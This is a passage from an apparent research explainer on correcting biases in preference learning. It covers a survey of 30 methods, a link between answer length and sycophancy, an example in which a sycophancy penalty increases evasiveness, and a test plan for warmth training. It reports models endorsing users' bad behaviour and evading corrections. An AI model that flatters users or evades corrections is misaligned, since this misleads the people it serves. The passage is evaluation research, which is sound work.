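Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that its correction worked without side effects. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting; these include the two methods above, counted because of the re-tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated list of off-target traits. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward in a policy's own answers.

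None of the 30 measured how confident a trained policy's answers were, even though a length penalty is likely to affect this. The survey shows a gap in the evidence, and some of these methods may well have succeeded. The GRPO test of BiasReducer comes closer to what a developer needs because it scored several traits in the trained policies' answers.

Substitution requires the traits to be correlated, so Lamparth and colleagues looked for a correlation between length and sycophancy in existing data. They analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

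The link depends on how one measures sycophancy. The same models also gave a separate verdict on who was at fault. When the researchers used that verdict as the label, the difference was only 15 characters, and the interval just included zero. The two labels agreed on 72% of answers. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the link reversed direction when human and model judges disagreed. The current version omits this claim, and neither of its labels comes from a person.

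If short answers endorse bad behaviour more often, a length penalty could increase such endorsements. The GRPO experiment does not rule this out, because it tested whether models abandon correct answers to factual questions. The correlation could simply arise because explaining why someone is wrong takes more words than agreeing with them, in which case a length penalty would partly penalise explaining disagreement.

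### Whether separate heads or several penalties solve the problem

Splitting the reward makes it possible to penalise sycophancy while rewarding warmth, but both heads can be accurate and still leave a gap. Consider a fifth answer to the antibiotics prompt:

"I'm so sorry, that sounds like a hard week. I hope you feel better soon."

This answer, E, is warm and endorses nothing, but the user still believes that antibiotics will cure a cold. Accurate heads for warmth and sycophancy give E the same scores as A, the answer that corrects this belief. Training on those two heads therefore leaves the ratio of E to A unchanged, so if the starting model evades more often than it corrects, the trained model will too.

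Penalising sycophancy can increase evasiveness. In the earlier Gaussian example, warmth and sycophancy had a correlation of 0.6. Suppose evasiveness has a correlation of 0.3 with warmth and −0.3 with sycophancy, the latter because an evasive answer avoids endorsing anything.

| Reward | Change in warmth | Change in sycophancy | Change in evasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| warmth | $1/\beta$ | $0.6/\beta$ | $0.3/\beta$ |
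| warmth − 0.6 × sycophancy | $0.64/\beta$ | 0 | $0.48/\beta$ |

The penalty keeps sycophancy constant, as intended, but evasiveness now rises by 0.75 for each unit of warmth gained, up from 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever an unmeasured trait has the right correlations.

A third head for evasiveness would let the trainer hold that trait level too, but raising warmth by one standard deviation would then take a KL divergence of 1.29, compared with 0.78 when only sycophancy has to stay level. Unmeasured traits could still move.

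Subtracting several traits at once has the same limits. It can bring linear reliance on all of them to zero on the fixed set, but not necessarily on the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers who use such methods claim only that they found no substitution among the traits they measured. They also warn that removing two coupled traits together may remove useful information that both carry.

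A limit with a learned multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, can adjust to changes during training, while a coefficient fitted beforehand cannot. But it protects only the traits that have a cost model.

### A test plan for a warmth intervention

To show that a model has become warmer without becoming more sycophantic, a developer should compare policies trained from at least two starting models of different families. Testing more than one matters because, under the impossibility proof, the starting model alone can determine whether the same reward succeeds. The developer should report the results for each starting model separately, since an average could hide a failure.

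Each starting model needs a control that goes through the same training without the warmth component. For supervised fine-tuning, this is a model trained on neutral paraphrases. For reinforcement learning, it is a model trained with every reward term except warmth. The effect of the warmth component on trait $j$ is then

$$D_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{warm}}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{control}}[\phi_j]$$

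Comparing both with the untrained model as well shows what the rest of the training did.

Each test question should have six versions, combining the presence or absence of expressed sadness with a false belief, a true belief or no belief from the user. Prompts with true beliefs are necessary because a model could lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone. The model should answer in free text, since free-text accuracy fell in the length experiment while multiple-choice accuracy held steady.

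| Trait | Prompts | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | sad user, no belief | no rise over the control |
| Endorsing a false belief | false belief, with and without sadness | rise above the limit |
| Correcting a false belief explicitly | the same | fall, which would indicate evasion |
| Agreeing with a true belief | true belief, with and without sadness | fall |
| Factual accuracy | no belief, with and without sadness | fall below the limit |
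| Stated confidence | no belief, with and without sadness | a wider gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Length and refusals | all | a change that could explain the other results |

The judge that supplied the training reward should not also grade these answers. People should check a sample of the grades, especially those for warmth and for corrections softened so much that they no longer correct anything.

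The developer also needs to set a limit on drift before seeing the results. Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change as zero if it falls within the margin of sampling error, but a smaller test has a wider margin and is therefore more likely to miss drift. It is safer to set the limit at the largest acceptable increase and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it.

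Suppose the control endorses 10% of false beliefs and the developer will accept a rise of at most 2 percentage points. With 500 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. Even if the two models scored the same, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 3.1 points, so the test could not rule out an unacceptable rise. About 2,800 prompts per model would give an 80% chance of passing if warmth training truly had no effect on sycophancy. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, so using the same prompts for both models may reduce the number needed.

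Testing each model on more prompts cannot make up for having too few training runs. With four runs at the highest length penalty, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 23 points wide, even though each model was tested on 1,000 questions. The developer should therefore train several models in each condition and include the variation between them in the interval. The same limit should apply separately to sad users, because a warm model may perform worse for them while its average over all prompts stays the same.

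Finally, people should read a sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote which, and describe any differences they notice. They may find a trait that no one thought to measure. The developer can then define a score for that trait and test it on new prompts, since reusing the answers that suggested the trait would bias the estimate of how much the models differ.
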